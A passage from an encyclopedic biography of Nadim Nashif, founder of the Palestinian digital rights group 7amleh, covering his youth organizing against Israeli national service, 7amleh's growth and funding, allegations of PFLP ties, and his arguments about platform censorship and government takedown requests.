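# Nadim Nashif: Palestinian organizer and founder of 7amleh

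## What did Nashif do before 7amleh?

Nadim Nashif is a Palestinian citizen of Israel who founded and runs 7amleh, an organization that campaigns for Palestinian digital rights. Its name is Arabic for "campaign", and its formal English title is the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media. Digital rights are human rights online, mainly free expression, privacy and access to the internet. Much of 7amleh's work concerns content moderation, which is how platforms decide, using software or people, whether to remove, limit or leave up what users post. Before 7amleh opened in Haifa in 2013, Nashif had spent at least a decade organizing young people, most of it at an association called Baladna. The Israeli press first quoted him at length on whether Arab school-leavers should volunteer for the state.

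Palestinian citizens of Israel are the Palestinians who remained inside the new state after 1948, and their descendants. They are about a fifth of the population, and they vote and sit in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Israeli newspapers usually call them Israeli Arabs. Most Jewish Israelis go into the army after high school, but Arab citizens are mostly exempt. The Media Line's *Grassroots groups fight state's drive to recruit young volunteers* explained that the exemption was traditionally meant to spare them from fighting other Arabs. Men from the Druze, an Arabic-speaking religious minority, do serve. Not serving is a disadvantage, because army service brings benefits and many employers ask for it.

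### Balad and the early posts

Early in his career, Nashif founded and coordinated the youth wing of the political party Balad, according to his biography at Al-Shabaka, a Palestinian policy network. Balad (the Hebrew acronym for the National Democratic Assembly, and Arabic for "country") took shape before the 1996 election. The party wants Israel to become a state of all its citizens instead of a Jewish state. In its *Principles and Aims*, the party also demands that Israel recognize its Palestinian citizens as a national minority, with control over their own education and media, and promises to build up Palestinian institutions inside Israel.

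Because of that programme, Jewish politicians have repeatedly tried to bar Balad's candidates from elections. For years the Supreme Court overturned the bans. But in *We, the Palestinian citizens, stopped Israel's government of extermination*, Zoubi (2026) reported that Balad's chair, Sami Abu Shehadeh, withdrew in October 2026 after the court's president indicated that most of the justices would uphold his disqualification. The Joint List, the alliance in which Balad ran, still won 11 of the Knesset's 120 seats.

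After the youth wing, Nashif became a director at the Committee for Educational Guidance for Arab Students. The Al-Shabaka biography has no dates for either post, but the youth wing can hardly be older than the party, so his time there began in the later 1990s at the earliest. At some point before Baladna, he also worked with coexistence groups, which bring Jewish and Arab citizens together. This comes from The Jerusalem Post's *Service not included*, a long report from early 2008 that is the best single source on these years. Coexistence work is compatible with Balad's position, described in Adalah's *The National Democratic Assembly*, that coexistence is desirable if it rests on equal citizenship. Nashif later said much the same.

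### Baladna

Nashif co-founded Baladna, the Association for Arab Youth, in 2000, according to The Jerusalem Post. Other accounts say 2001, and the Anna Lindh Foundation, a Euro-Mediterranean cultural body, gives the date as February 2001. The difference may just be the time between starting the group and registering it. Short biographies tend to call Nashif the founder, but the International Coalition of Sites of Conscience's profile of the association, *Baladna*, credits "a group of young Palestinians", so "co-founder" is the safer term.

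No national organization was working with Arab youth in 2001, according to *Nidaa Nassar and Baladna*, the European Endowment for Democracy's profile of the association under a later director. Baladna trained teenagers and students in organizing, advocacy and argument. The Jerusalem Post's reporter visited its office in an old apartment building in Haifa's Wadi Nisnas neighborhood and noticed a corner full of textbooks on parliamentary debate.

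Baladna's closeness to Balad is harder to establish. The association calls itself non-partisan. Rofe-Ofir wrote in *Arab-Israeli MK*, a report for the Israeli news site Ynet, that Balad members set it up and that young people from across the political spectrum took part. Both may well be true. Nashif came from the party's youth wing, and the association's name is the party's name with the Arabic ending for "our". Khaled Anabtawi, who headed Baladna's best-known campaign around 2011, seems to be the man ECFR's *Balad* lists as the party's secretary general from August 2024. These links don't make Baladna a party organ, and no source shows that Balad directed its work.

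### The campaign against national service

Civilian national service let people exempt from the army, mostly religious Jewish women, spend a year or two volunteering in schools, hospitals and welfare services. Some 11,000 Jewish citizens were serving in 2008. After a state commission's study, the government created a new administration in 2007 to run the programme and recruit more Arabs aged 18 to 21. Volunteers received a small stipend, then education and housing grants and help finding work. They could usually serve in their own towns.

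Baladna began its campaign in the autumn of 2007 under the slogan "National service – your way to the army". In *Arab-Israeli group*, Nahmias quoted Nashif as fearing that the government's decision would lead to compulsory service for all young Arabs. The association worked with the Higher Arab Monitoring Committee, the umbrella body of Arab leaders in Israel, and aimed its material at teenagers. The hip-hop group DAM recorded a song against service, flyers showed how many Arab leaders opposed the plan, and a protest conference in Haifa was titled "I Will Not Serve". Baladna's staff also took a mobile exhibit around Arab towns and villages. They told audiences about former volunteers who had not received what the state promised them, and asked whether a year of service helped anyone find a job.

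By about 2011 some 4,000 teenagers had attended Baladna's seminars, Anabtawi told The Media Line, and the association had made three short films. One was a telephone conversation in which a young woman disputes the idea that Arabs must serve before they can have full civil rights. Another showed, with figures, that the stipend paid much less than a minimum-wage job. A good share of the effort went into workshops in schools and youth movements. Much of the rest went into online media, which was the closest Baladna's work in these years came to what 7amleh later did.

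Nashif told The Jerusalem Post that he considered volunteering an important value. He objected to making it a term of the relationship between the state and its citizens, and above all to making it "a prerequisite to receiving one's rights". He said he wanted to belong to the collective, but "as I am", without having to play the "good Arab" who does as he is told.

In February 2011, in Right to Education's *Israel's discriminatory civil service program challenged*, he supported the principle by comparing the Druze with the Haredim, who are ultra-Orthodox Jews. He said the Druze serve in the army but face the same state discrimination in infrastructure and education as other Arabs, while the Haredim do not serve and have their rights anyway. He concluded that first-class citizenship in Israel depends on religion or ethnicity and has little to do with service. If his description of the two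 groups is right, this is a good argument against offering Arab citizens equality in exchange for service, because the Druze case suggests that serving is not enough and the Haredi case suggests that it is not necessary. The argument does not address the more modest claim made by most defenders of the programme, that a year in a hospital might do some good to the 19-year-old who spends it there.

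His worry about conditions had some basis. In late 2010 the Education Ministry announced that Palestinian candidates for teaching jobs would get thirty extra points in selection if they had done national service. Adalah, a legal center for Arab rights in Israel, objected that service has no bearing on how well a person teaches and that the preference broke the equal opportunities law of 1988. After an outcry, the ministry said it would reconsider.

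The campaign pushed hardest on the programme's military connection, for which the evidence is mixed. Nashif said that the programme's planners all came from the security establishment, and some of the most important certainly did. Reuven Gal, the first head of the new administration, had been a deputy national security adviser and a leading psychologist in the army and navy. Ami Ayalon, the minister in charge until 2009, had led both the navy and the Shin Bet, the internal security service. Volunteers also received the same certificate as discharged soldiers when they finished. Nashif also said that the state would automatically move volunteers into military positions in wartime, but that article gives no other source for the claim. The compulsory service he feared in 2007 did not follow, and a 2026 Tel Aviv University poll of Arab citizens still asked about a voluntary scheme.

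### Zahalka's words and the mousetrap poster

The most notorious remark in the dispute came from Jamal Zahalka, a Balad member of the Knesset, who said that anyone who did national service would become "a leper" and that Arab society would vomit such people out. Rofe-Ofir reported the remark from the Haifa conference in 2007, but a later article in the American Jewish newspaper The Forward placed it in February 2008.

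Nashif did not use this language, and his colleagues rejected it. Manar Yacoub, who managed the campaign in 2008, told The Jerusalem Post that Baladna would not call people lepers even if they joined the army, and that people were free to accept or reject its position. Nashif complained that the media showed only the extremists, when many opponents of the plan supported coexistence. The director of the Monitoring Committee also wanted to argue with volunteers and keep them in the community. Still, Baladna had initiated the conference, and Zahalka's line spread most widely.

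Government representatives who went to talk to young Arabs about the programme complained of harassment and physical attacks. Marlen Rizk, who supervised volunteers for the Association for Civic Equality, set up in 2007 specifically for Arab volunteers, told The Media Line that students in the town of Shfaram had torn up her pamphlets and trodden on them. Neither newspaper linked these incidents to Baladna, but they help to explain why Sar-Shalom Jerbi, by then the head of the national service directorate, complained to the attorney general about a Baladna poster that showed service as a mousetrap. Jerbi called it "a real danger of incitement" and warned of physical harm to volunteers. The Media Line judged that the campaign broke no law, and the poster can also be read more mildly, since it shows the mice as victims of a trap set by the state. Nashif's only recorded defense of the campaign's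 imagery predates Jerbi's complaint. When asked in 2008 why Baladna's posters showed only threats and not the citizens it hoped to raise, he shrugged and said that a negative campaign needed negative images.

### The case for the programme

Gal dismissed these objections. He told The Jerusalem Post that the government's decision explicitly made service voluntary, that a law was coming to guarantee this, and that anyone who thought otherwise was "paranoid". He also disputed the complaint that nobody had consulted Arab leaders. He said the committee that designed the programme had asked the Monitoring Committee and other leading Arab bodies for permanent representatives, and all of them had refused. One Arab supporter agreed to attend a single meeting, but only if his name stayed off the attendance list, because he expected threats. If Gal's account is right, the Arab leadership's absence from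 the planning was at least partly its own choice. Ibrahim Sarsur, of the Ra'am-Ta'al party, wanted to hand the Arab part of the programme over entirely to the Monitoring Committee.

Nashif's sharpest exchange with Gal was over money. Gal had presented the programme as one of several measures to close the gap in government spending between Jewish and Arab towns. "This is a joke," Nashif replied. He argued that an 18-year-old volunteer could not repair sixty years of underfunding and neglect, which needed a government plan and years of work. He was surely right about the scale of the problem, though Gal had not claimed that volunteers alone would solve it.

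Nadia Hilu, an Arab member of the Knesset for the Labor party, defended the volunteers. She had been a social worker and had run an early childhood center in Jaffa, where volunteers made a practical difference and often came back. She argued that Arab towns needed the help and that no politician had the right to stigmatize young people for a free choice. In her view, people who feared that a year in a school or clinic would make young Arabs forget who they were had very little confidence in them or in the families that raised them. Rizk added that volunteers could leave whenever they liked and got a free year of university, and that high school graduates in many villages had nothing else to do.

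The two sides were often addressing different questions, so one can accept both Nashif's answer to his and Hilu's answer to hers. Nashif was asking what the state owed Arab citizens as a group, whether or not they served, while Hilu and Rizk were asking what a young woman in a particular village could do next year. Most of the early Arab volunteers were women.

### What young Arabs thought

Both camps cited polls to claim that public opinion was on their side. Sammy Smooha, a sociologist at the University of Haifa, told The Jerusalem Post that more than 70 percent of young Arabs supported a service programme and that their leaders' views differed from theirs. His figure probably came from the survey that *Civic Service for Arabs in Israel* (Smooha and Nohad, 2014) described. Baladna ran its own survey with the Jaffa Center for Research in the summer of 2009. A second University of Haifa survey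 followed, which The Jerusalem Post's *Survey* covered in early 2010.

| Date | Who ran it | Who answered | The question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2007 | Smooha and Nohad | 206 Arabs aged 16–22, within a sample of 910 | Support for volunteer civic service | 75% in favor |
| Summer 2009 | Baladna and the Jaffa Center | More than 500 Palestinian citizens aged 17–20 | Whether Arab citizens "should support and participate" in the programme | 53.8% strongly against, 17.2% strongly for |
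| Early 2010 (published) | University of Haifa | Arabs under 23, including present and past volunteers | Support for volunteering for national service | 54% in favor, down from 77% two years before |

Differences in wording explain much of the gap between the last two results, which showed a majority against service in one survey and a majority for it a few months later. Haifa's researchers asked about support for volunteering. Baladna asked whether Arab citizens *should* support the programme and take part in it, and a teenager could easily disagree with that while thinking that volunteers should be left in peace. In Baladna's survey, 48.4 percent gave their Palestinian Arab identity as the main reason for opposing service, and 26.8 percent gave the belief that it prepared the ground for the draft. *Poll* (2009), from the Palestinian news agency WAFA, overstated another of Baladna's findings.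 Its headline gave 63.7 percent as the share who opposed national service, but those respondents had called service an impractical way to create equality.

Both pollsters had taken sides. Baladna ran its survey as part of the campaign, and Smooha had called the Arab leaders' objections disingenuous. The fall from 77 to 54 percent therefore deserves more weight than any single figure, because it comes from a university whose best-known expert on the subject favored the programme. The Forward's *Israeli Arabs Lose Enthusiasm for National Service* attributed the fall to the leaders' opposition and named Baladna's campaign. That is plausible, but Israel's war in Gaza in the winter of 2008–09 fell between the two surveys and could have turned young Arabs against serving the state even without the campaign.

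Meanwhile the number of volunteers kept rising, from 240 in 2006 to over 1,550 some five years later, according to the directorate's figures in The Media Line. If the campaign aimed to make young Arabs shun the programme, it appears to have failed. The Monitoring Committee's director had already argued in 2007 that the number would have been several times higher without the campaign, but nobody can test that claim. The count is also a poor measure of enthusiasm. Recruiters and the education minister both said that applicants outnumbered places, so the totals partly depended on the state's budget. The volunteers were also a small group, at most a few percent of Arabs their age.

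Any effect the campaign had on opinion does not seem to have lasted. Rudnitzky (2026), in *New Trend Survey Among Arab Citizens of Israel*, found that 75.8 percent of Arab citizens favored voluntary non-military service for Arab high school graduates, as did 69.1 percent of those aged 18 to 34.

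## How did he found 7amleh and what did it become?

7amleh opened in Haifa in 2013 as a place where Palestinian groups could learn to campaign online. Its work on digital rights came later. In a profile at the Anna Lindh Foundation, 7amleh said that Palestinian issues weren't visible enough abroad and that Palestinians needed to be better at online advocacy. Social media spread information quickly and young people already used it, so campaigns there could reach people who would otherwise never have come across them.

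7amleh still called itself a new organization when it wrote another entry at the Anna Lindh Foundation, listing courses for activists and citizen journalists in Israel, the West Bank and, most recently, Gaza. Trainees learned to campaign on YouTube, SoundCloud, Vimeo and Facebook. 7amleh also made videos with other organizations on house demolitions, violence against women and the rights of people under arrest. It wanted to build a website, Lam Shamel, to host the trainees' work, but was still looking for funding.

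### Project X

The best-documented of the early films, *Project X*, came out of a partnership with Baladna. Nadim Hamed directed the six-minute film, which went online in June 2014 as part of a campaign called "I am an Arab; I will not serve". This campaign was about the army, unlike Baladna's campaign against national service. 7amleh's *Project X* (2015) named the Arab Cultural Association as a third partner and attributed the campaign to the army's growing efforts to recruit Palestinians.

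+972 Magazine's *Palestinian short film tackles emotional impact of conscription* described the film's plot. A recruiter offers an 18-year-old Palestinian land and a chance that "can open a million doors". The young man replies that he doesn't want to hurt anyone. In a dark operating room, Hebrew-speaking doctors examine his "programming" and find resistance in his heart, in the form of a woman he dreams about. One doctor orders the other to erase her. She tells the young man she is afraid he will give up on himself.

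Nashif, speaking as Baladna's director, said they wanted "to make a different kind of video" and to show what recruitment does to a person's sense of self. The film was more ambitious than a flyer, but its idea resembled that of Baladna's mousetrap poster. It had nearly 4,000 views when +972 wrote about it, soon after its release.

### Founder or co-founder

Nashif introduced himself as "Founder and Director" when he accepted an award in 2020, and the Global Network Initiative and International Media Support's *Nadim Nashif* also call him the founder. Al-Shabaka and the civil society alliance CIVICUS call him a co-founder. None of these accounts names another founder. "Co-founder" is the more cautious description, as it was for Baladna, but there is little evidence for it. Sources give his other title as either general director or executive director. These are almost certainly the same job,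 since "general director" is the literal English translation of the usual Arabic title.

It is harder to say when he began to run the organization. +972 quoted him as Baladna's director in June 2014, although 7amleh had produced the film. In a February 2015 report on four training workshops led by its coordinator, Rasha Hilwi, 7amleh (2015) listed Nashif among the guest trainers as "Director of Baladna". The first clear evidence of the change is a January 2017 press release that called him the director of 7amleh. He may have helped to found 7amleh and left the daily work to others for its first couple of years, or he may have been running both organizations and using the better-known title. Either way, he was still leading Baladna well after 7amleh opened, and moved fully to 7amleh sometime before 2017.

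### From training to digital rights

7amleh began to study the internet as well as teach people to use it. Its annual *Hashtag Palestine* reports, the second of which covered 2016, reviewed what Palestinians were posting about. Another report counted cases of incitement against Arabs on Israeli social media. In June 2017, 7amleh joined the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of groups that work on internet rights. That year 7amleh also published a study of threats to Palestinians' internet freedom. APC noted that the study covered the Israeli authorities, the Palestinian Authority in the West Bank, Hamas in Gaza and the social media companies.

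In an interview with APC shortly afterwards, Nashif described what was still a wide range of projects. 7amleh was training residents of Al-Zarnouq, a village in the Negev desert that Israel does not recognize, to document abuses and speak for themselves online. It had also campaigned against violence toward women and against sectarianism, and had just begun a campaign with alQaws, a Palestinian LGBTQ organization. He said that both Israel and the Palestinian Authority restricted its work and that funders were hard to find.

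The Palestine Digital Activism Forum, which 7amleh first held near Ramallah in January 2017, did the most to establish the organization in the field. Nashif told APC that 250 people and 25 speakers came, while 7amleh (2017) had reported more than 200 participants and 21 speakers in its press release. Nashif presented a survey of young Palestinians' digital security, which found that a quarter of accounts had been hacked.

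The forum brought the companies together with their critics. Simon Milner, a Facebook policy director whose region included the Middle East, denied that the company had any agreement with Israel. He said that the same rules applied to every user and that removals depended solely on the reports Facebook received. But under such a system, a well-organized group can get more of its opponents' posts removed than a disorganized one can, even when the rules are the same for everyone.

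The forum became an annual event. Almost 300 people attended in 2018, according to The New Arab's *Major Palestine forum tackles challenges and trends of digital activism* (2018). More than 700 attended in 2019, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation that helps fund 7amleh. The eighth forum, in June 2024, focused on artificial intelligence and drew more than 1,200 people. EFF's *Palestine Digital Activism Forum* (2024) advertised it as free and entirely online, so its attendance isn't really comparable with that of a meeting in Ramallah. Just over 900 people took part in 2025.

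7amleh's work on the Palestinian Authority's cybercrime law is the clearest evidence that it did not target only Israel and the platforms. APC reported that the law was a subject of the second forum, and 7amleh's report on 2017, published at APC, counted opposition to the law among the year's major social media campaigns. More than a year after the law took effect, 7amleh held a study day on it with UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. Index on Censorship's *Digital Activism 2020* (2020) said 7amleh had "worked towards amendments", which does not establish that it won any.

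That credit came with Index's 2020 Freedom of Expression Award for digital activism. Index, a British free speech organization, also cited the first digital security manual in Arabic and 7amleh's training in Palestinian schools. 7amleh later joined the Global Network Initiative, in which technology companies and human rights groups work together on free expression and privacy. The initiative's executive director, Jason Pielemeier, praised 7amleh's ability to advocate "in complex situations".

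Journalists also began to rely on 7amleh for figures that were otherwise hard to get. Fox (2019), in *Palestinians fight for their digital rights*, cited 7amleh's estimate that Israel had arrested about 350 Palestinians for online incitement in 2018, but warned that the number was hard to corroborate because the government routinely withheld the data. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle published the article, which disclosed that the broadcaster's training academy had helped pay for that year's forum.

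Since 2021, 7amleh has collected complaints through an online observatory called 7or. 7amleh says it documented 3,576 cases there in 2024, 797 of censorship and 2,779 of violent content. In 566 of them, it got accounts restored or secured, or violent posts removed. The observatory also supplied the 3,520 cases behind a joint report with Fabio Cristiano of Utrecht University. *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds* (Kishtwari, 2026) covered that report in August 2026. Because people choose whether to submit a case, the collection can show what happened to particular users but not how often Palestinians fare worse than everyone else.

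7amleh has never stopped training people, and training still reaches more people than any of its other in-person work. In 2024 it trained 5,002 people, including 3,912 school and university students who learned to protect their data. In 2025 it trained 3,294 people in digital security, including more than 1,000 children.

### Size and funders

By 2024, 7amleh had grown beyond Haifa, and its staff included an advocacy officer for the European Union and a national organizer in the United States. In its annual report for 2025, it called itself "small but determined" and gave no headcount.

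The most recent budget figures are for 2022, when 7amleh had an income of 4.4 million shekels (roughly $1.3 million) and spent 3.6 million. They appear in NGO Monitor's *7amleh*, a hostile profile, but one that takes its list of donors from 7amleh's own filings with the Israeli registrar of non-profits. Added up over five years, the largest donors were these:

| Donor | Total for 2019–2023, in shekels |
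|---|---|
| European Union | 1,755,000 |
| UNICEF | 1,331,000 |
| Open Society Foundation | 1,099,000 |
| Deutsche Welle | 961,000 |
| Switzerland | 933,000 |
| Norway | 931,000 |
| ActionAid | 734,000 |
| Konrad Adenauer Foundation | 691,000 |
| UN Development Programme | 668,000 |

7amleh's *About Us* confirms that most of the money comes from "foreign governmental entities", a disclosure that Israeli law requires. Such funding makes an organization vulnerable to political pressure on its donors, as 7amleh found in 2023. Some of the money pays for work that isn't directed against Israeli policy. Norway's grant for 2020–2023, for instance, was partly meant to bring the Palestinian Authority and private Palestinian companies into line with human rights law.

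### The allegations

By 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had made 7amleh a trusted partner, which gave it a direct channel for reporting posts and commenting on Meta's rules. 7amleh also sat on a Twitter advisory council. In May 2022, around the time officials from both companies spoke at 7amleh's forum, a group of critics argued that it should have neither position because of what they described as its ties to the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP). The PFLP is a Palestinian faction with an armed wing, and the United States and the European Union list it as a terrorist organization.

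The Jewish Press (2022) ran a long article from TPS, an Israeli news agency. JNS's *Why is Meta funding and platforming a terror-linked NGO?* was an opinion piece by Yifa Segal, a lawyer who had been chief of staff to Israel's ambassador in Washington. ADN America relayed the claims of the Zachor Legal Institute, a pro-Israel think tank. These were not really separate investigations, since they share most of their examples, and one sentence about 7amleh's influence on Meta's algorithm appears almost word for word in both Zachor's statement and the TPS article.

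The largest file comes from NGO Monitor, an Israeli research group that examines organizations critical of Israel and lobbies their donors. The Swiss broadcaster RTS has called the group close to the Israeli government, while NGO Monitor says it is independent and takes no government money.

Much of the case against 7amleh concerns its partners. It founded a digital rights coalition whose members include Al-Haq and Addameer, two Palestinian human rights organizations, and campaigned with both over how Google's maps show Palestine. In 2018 it worked with a farmers' union on a campaign about the West Bank. In October 2021 Israel declared all three, and three other groups, to be terrorist organizations acting for the PFLP. 7amleh ran the Google and farming campaigns before then, when they were legal, but it stayed in the coalition afterwards. How much these ties matter depends on whether the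 designations were justified, which remains disputed. Nine European governments said in July 2022 that Israel had given them no substantial information to justify changing their policy toward the six groups, but the US Treasury sanctioned Addameer in 2025 over alleged PFLP links.

The critics also point to shared staff. A monitoring officer at 7amleh listed a second job at Al-Haq on LinkedIn, and an advocacy manager had been a lawyer there until January 2022. This shows that the two organizations were close, but it is evidence of a link to the PFLP only if Al-Haq is part of the PFLP. The critics also cite the conviction of a digital security trainer whom Israel jailed for seven months in 2018, but that conviction was for belonging to a student bloc of Hamas, not the PFLP.

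The Jewish Press and JNS report that Nashif called Leila Khaled, who hijacked airliners for the PFLP, a "resistance icon", but neither gives a place or date. In 2020, 7amleh complained that Google listed Israel as the birthplace of several "distinguished Palestinian personalities". They included Ghassan Kanafani, a PFLP spokesman and one of the best-known Palestinian novelists, and Sabri al-Banna, better known as Abu Nidal, whose group killed or wounded almost 900 people by NGO Monitor's count. A complaint about birthplaces is not an endorsement of violence, and Kanafani's books would put him on most such lists, but "distinguished" is much harder to defend as a description of Abu Nidal.

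The most serious material is a set of social media posts by people at 7amleh. On October 7, 2023, the day of Hamas's attack on Israel, the board member Neveen Abu Rahmoun, a former member of the Knesset for Balad, wrote that the "message of the resistance is clear" and that it would escalate. Two days later a project coordinator wrote that the only important value of a person under occupation was the extent of his resistance, "in all possible means". In 2015 the monitoring officer shared pictures from an attack on a Jerusalem synagogue, in which two men murdered five Israelis, with the comment "Heroes". NGO Monitor chose and translated these personal posts. They do not show that the PFLP has any control over 7amleh, but 7amleh advises platforms on what counts as incitement and can fairly expect questions about them.

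In November 2023, The Jerusalem Post reported on NGO Monitor's *7amleh's Gaslighting*, which criticized 7amleh's evidence. 7amleh had counted 283 "censorship violations" on Meta's platforms since the war began. NGO Monitor objected that 7amleh had not defined censorship or shown that Meta had misapplied its own rules. The objection is reasonable, because a count of removals includes posts that deserved removal. NGO Monitor's own evidence was weaker. It cited posts celebrating the massacre that its staff had come across on Facebook, and admitted that this was anecdotal. Such posts show that Meta missed some incitement, but Meta could also have removed posts that broke no rule.

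### What trusted partner status was worth

The Jewish Press and JNS said that Meta funded 7amleh. The Jewish Press based this on a general statement on Meta's website that trusted partners receive funding. Meta did not answer JNS's questions, and NGO Monitor's list of 7amleh's donors for 2019 to 2023 shows no payment from Meta.

The critics probably overrated 7amleh's influence as well. It has regular contact with Meta's policy staff, and in 2024 the company's director of human rights policy answered a letter 7amleh had drafted for a regional coalition. But that same year 7amleh led 73 organizations in a public campaign against Meta and gathered more than 52,000 signatures. It also appealed to the company's shareholders. Nashif told The Guardian that the problem was at least a decade old and that "we have not been seeing any real improvement". He had good reason to stress failure while campaigning,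 but 7amleh would have had little need for a petition if it could shape Meta's rules from the inside.

### The replies

7amleh replied most directly when Israel designated the six groups, its partners, in 2021. It said it stood with them, called the decision "a crime against civil society work" and promised to work to get it reversed.

In CIVICUS's *They label us antisemites or terrorists to silence us*, Nashif argued more broadly that such accusations "aim to paralyse Palestinian civil society" and stop it from recording abuses. He said the established Palestinian human rights organizations had been documenting events for more than four decades and clearly had nothing to do with terrorism or antisemitism, and he asked why so many governments failed to reject the charges. He said anyone prominent who stood up for Palestinians faced a smear campaign, and that 7amleh was trying to develop tools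 to deal with this.

He is right that an untested accusation can do harm, since donors and companies may decide a partner is no longer worth the trouble. But his argument is about the accusers' motives, and politically motivated accusers can still be right about a particular fact. He did not discuss Khaled, Abu Nidal or the posts by 7amleh's staff.

### The Swiss review

Switzerland investigated some of the accusations. On October 25, 2023, its foreign ministry suspended funding for eleven organizations working in Israel and the Palestinian territories, including 7amleh. The ministry wanted to check whether their public communications complied with its code of conduct and the anti-discrimination clause in their contracts. It was also examining where the money in its regional aid programme went. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the suspension and called the organizations respected human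 rights groups.

The results came within a month. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council decides to bring in legislation to ban Hamas* (2023), the financial analysis had so far found no irregularities. The review of conduct found no evidence of non-compliance by eight of the eleven organizations, whose contracts would continue. Switzerland ended its contracts with the other three, which The Swiss Times' *FDFA names Palestinian NGO excluded from Swiss aid* (2023) identified as the Palestinian Center for Human Rights, the Palestinian NGO Network and Al-Shabaka, where Nashif had been a policy analyst. 7amleh was therefore one of the eight that kept their contracts. The review was quick and covered whether 7amleh had met the terms of a grant, a narrower question than whether its partners had ties to the PFLP. Still, it was a check by a donor willing to stop funding organizations,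 as it had with the other three.

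## What has he argued about platforms, surveillance and AI?

Most of Nashif's writing on technology starts from the idea that the balance of power between Israelis and Palestinians carries over onto the internet. As people moved their lives online, he told CIVICUS, "the same power relations were replicated in the online world". One of his examples is PayPal, which he said serves Israelis but not Palestinians. He made a similar point about the spring of 2021, when hate speech rose alongside violence in the streets, saying that platforms "reflected what was happening on the ground" (AlTaher, 2022).

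He thinks the internet can help the weak as well as the strong. In The New Arab in February 2023, he credited live streams and phone videos with making the world more sympathetic to Palestinians, and he thinks this is why Israel wants to control what they post. He has also cited Sheikh Jarrah, a neighborhood of East Jerusalem where Palestinian families faced eviction in 2021, but his accounts don't quite match. He told CIVICUS that pressure from online supporters had stopped the evictions, but wrote in The New Arab that residents had live-streamed soldiers forcing them out of their homes.

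### Two routes to removal

Nashif describes two ways in which Palestinian posts disappear. In the first, software automatically deletes posts that contain certain keywords. These include the names of several Palestinian political movements, which platforms ban because Israel and the United States class the movements as terrorist organizations. Some activists put full stops between the letters of a name to avoid detection. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, 2025) describes another method, leaving the dots off Arabic letters, as ancient scribes did.

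The software does more than match keywords. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* described classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a post is to break a rule and act only above a certain level of confidence. Nashif also objects to the rules themselves. In an October 2017 policy brief for Al-Shabaka, *Surveillance of Palestinians and the Fight for Digital Rights*, he and Marwa Fatafta quoted a leaked Facebook rule against praising groups that "use violence to resist occupation of an internationally recognized state". They complained that Facebook's definition of terrorism covered people resisting an occupation but not violence by a state. Better software would not resolve this objection, because it would only apply the same rule more reliably.

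The second route runs through the Cyber Unit, part of Israel's State Attorney's Office. Security agencies and the police send it complaints, and Nashif says organized groups of users also report posts to it. The unit asks the platform to remove the post. It doesn't need a court order, and the company can refuse. Auslender (2021), in *Who gets to define incitement?*, called the arrangement unique to Israel.

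The Intercept (2026) obtained records of requests that Israel sent to Meta during the war with Iran. Some were about posts expressing outrage at far-right minister Itamar Ben-Gvir's visit to the Al-Aqsa Mosque. This is good evidence for Nashif's claim that the unit pursues political speech as well as calls to violence, though it doesn't show what share of the requests involve political speech.

### Do companies grant almost 90 percent of requests?

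Nashif told CIVICUS that companies take down "almost 90 per cent" of what the Israeli government asks them to. Israel's justice minister, Ayelet Shaked, gave early figures, which Fortune reported in *Why Facebook and Google Are Complying With Israel to Delete Certain Content* (2016) and Blum reported in *Israeli Justice Minister* (2017). Nashif's own articles cite two later counts from the Cyber Unit. The only figure from inside a company comes from leaked Meta data, which Ahmed, Rodelo and colleagues obtained and reported in *Meta whistleblowers reveal alleged Israeli-led censorship global campaign targeting pro-Palestinian speech* (2025).

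| Period | Where the figure comes from | Requests granted |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Shaked, on Facebook | 95% |
| 2016, full year | Cyber Unit | 69% (1,554 of 2,241 cases) |
| To February 2017 | Shaked, on internet companies | 78%, in full or in part |
| 2022 | Cyber Unit | 87% on Facebook, 84% on TikTok |
| 2023 | State Attorney's Office | 92% |
| From October 7, 2023 | Leaked Meta data | 94% |

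His figure is about right for recent years, and may be a little low, but it is not accurate for the whole period. Facebook declined to confirm Shaked's 95 percent, and the unit's own count for that year was far lower. In May 2021 the unit sent more than 1,500 requests in ten days, and Auslender reported that approvals had recently fallen by half.

Israeli officials supplied most of these numbers and had an interest in showing success, so it is important that Meta's internal data matches them. Meta's published lists are little help in checking the numbers, because they cover posts that were hidden in Israel but still visible elsewhere. For example, one of Meta's reports lists 51 items that allegedly broke a court order against naming a police officer under investigation.

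A high rate could mean either that Meta is deferring to a government, as Nashif believes, or that the unit mostly reports posts that do break Meta's rules. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told The Intercept that Meta's "acquiescence in lots of takedown requests has been a long-standing practice". That supports Nashif, but only a review of the posts could show which explanation is right.

### The "Facebook law"

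Under Israel's proposed "Facebook law", companies could no longer refuse. Nashif described the bill's early history in Al-Shabaka's *The Rise in Hate Speech Targeting Palestinians in Israeli Social Media* (2019). The Knesset passed it on a first reading in January 2017. In July 2018, as the bill neared its final vote, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked for it to be reconsidered after criticism at home and abroad. A ministerial committee approved a new version in late 2021.

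In *Israel's Facebook Bill* (The New Arab, July 2022), Nashif explained that the bill would let a judge, at the attorney general's request, order any website or app to remove a post if publishing it was a criminal offense and leaving it online endangered a person, the public or national security. News sites would come under the same rules as social media, and the state could block sites that disobeyed.

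Nashif considers both conditions far too vague. To show how broadly Israel can define incitement, he cited military law in the West Bank, which covers attempts to influence public opinion in a way that "could harm public safety or public order". This example is weaker than it looks because the bill would give the power to civilian judges. His objection to secret evidence is much stronger, since nobody can rebut evidence they have not seen. His articles are unclear about whether a post's author could take part in the case. In one passage he wrote that the bill would prevent authors from defending their work, and in another that they would have to go through complex proceedings to do so.

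The bill would at least require a judge's approval, which the Cyber Unit's requests do not. But the judge would hear only the state's side, in secret, which limits the safeguard, and companies could no longer refuse. Nashif also expects the law to affect posts that no court ever sees, because people might censor themselves, as he told Arab News in *Israel’s ‘Facebook bill’ threatens to escalate online censorship, experts say*. In February 2023, when the bill had still not passed, he warned that Netanyahu had the votes he had lacked in his previous term, though Nashif had earlier said that Netanyahu stopped the bill himself.

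### Does Facebook remove posts that break no rule?

Three inquiries are relevant to Nashif's claim that platforms remove legitimate Palestinian speech. They mostly assess whether posts broke the platform's rules rather than whether they were lawful.

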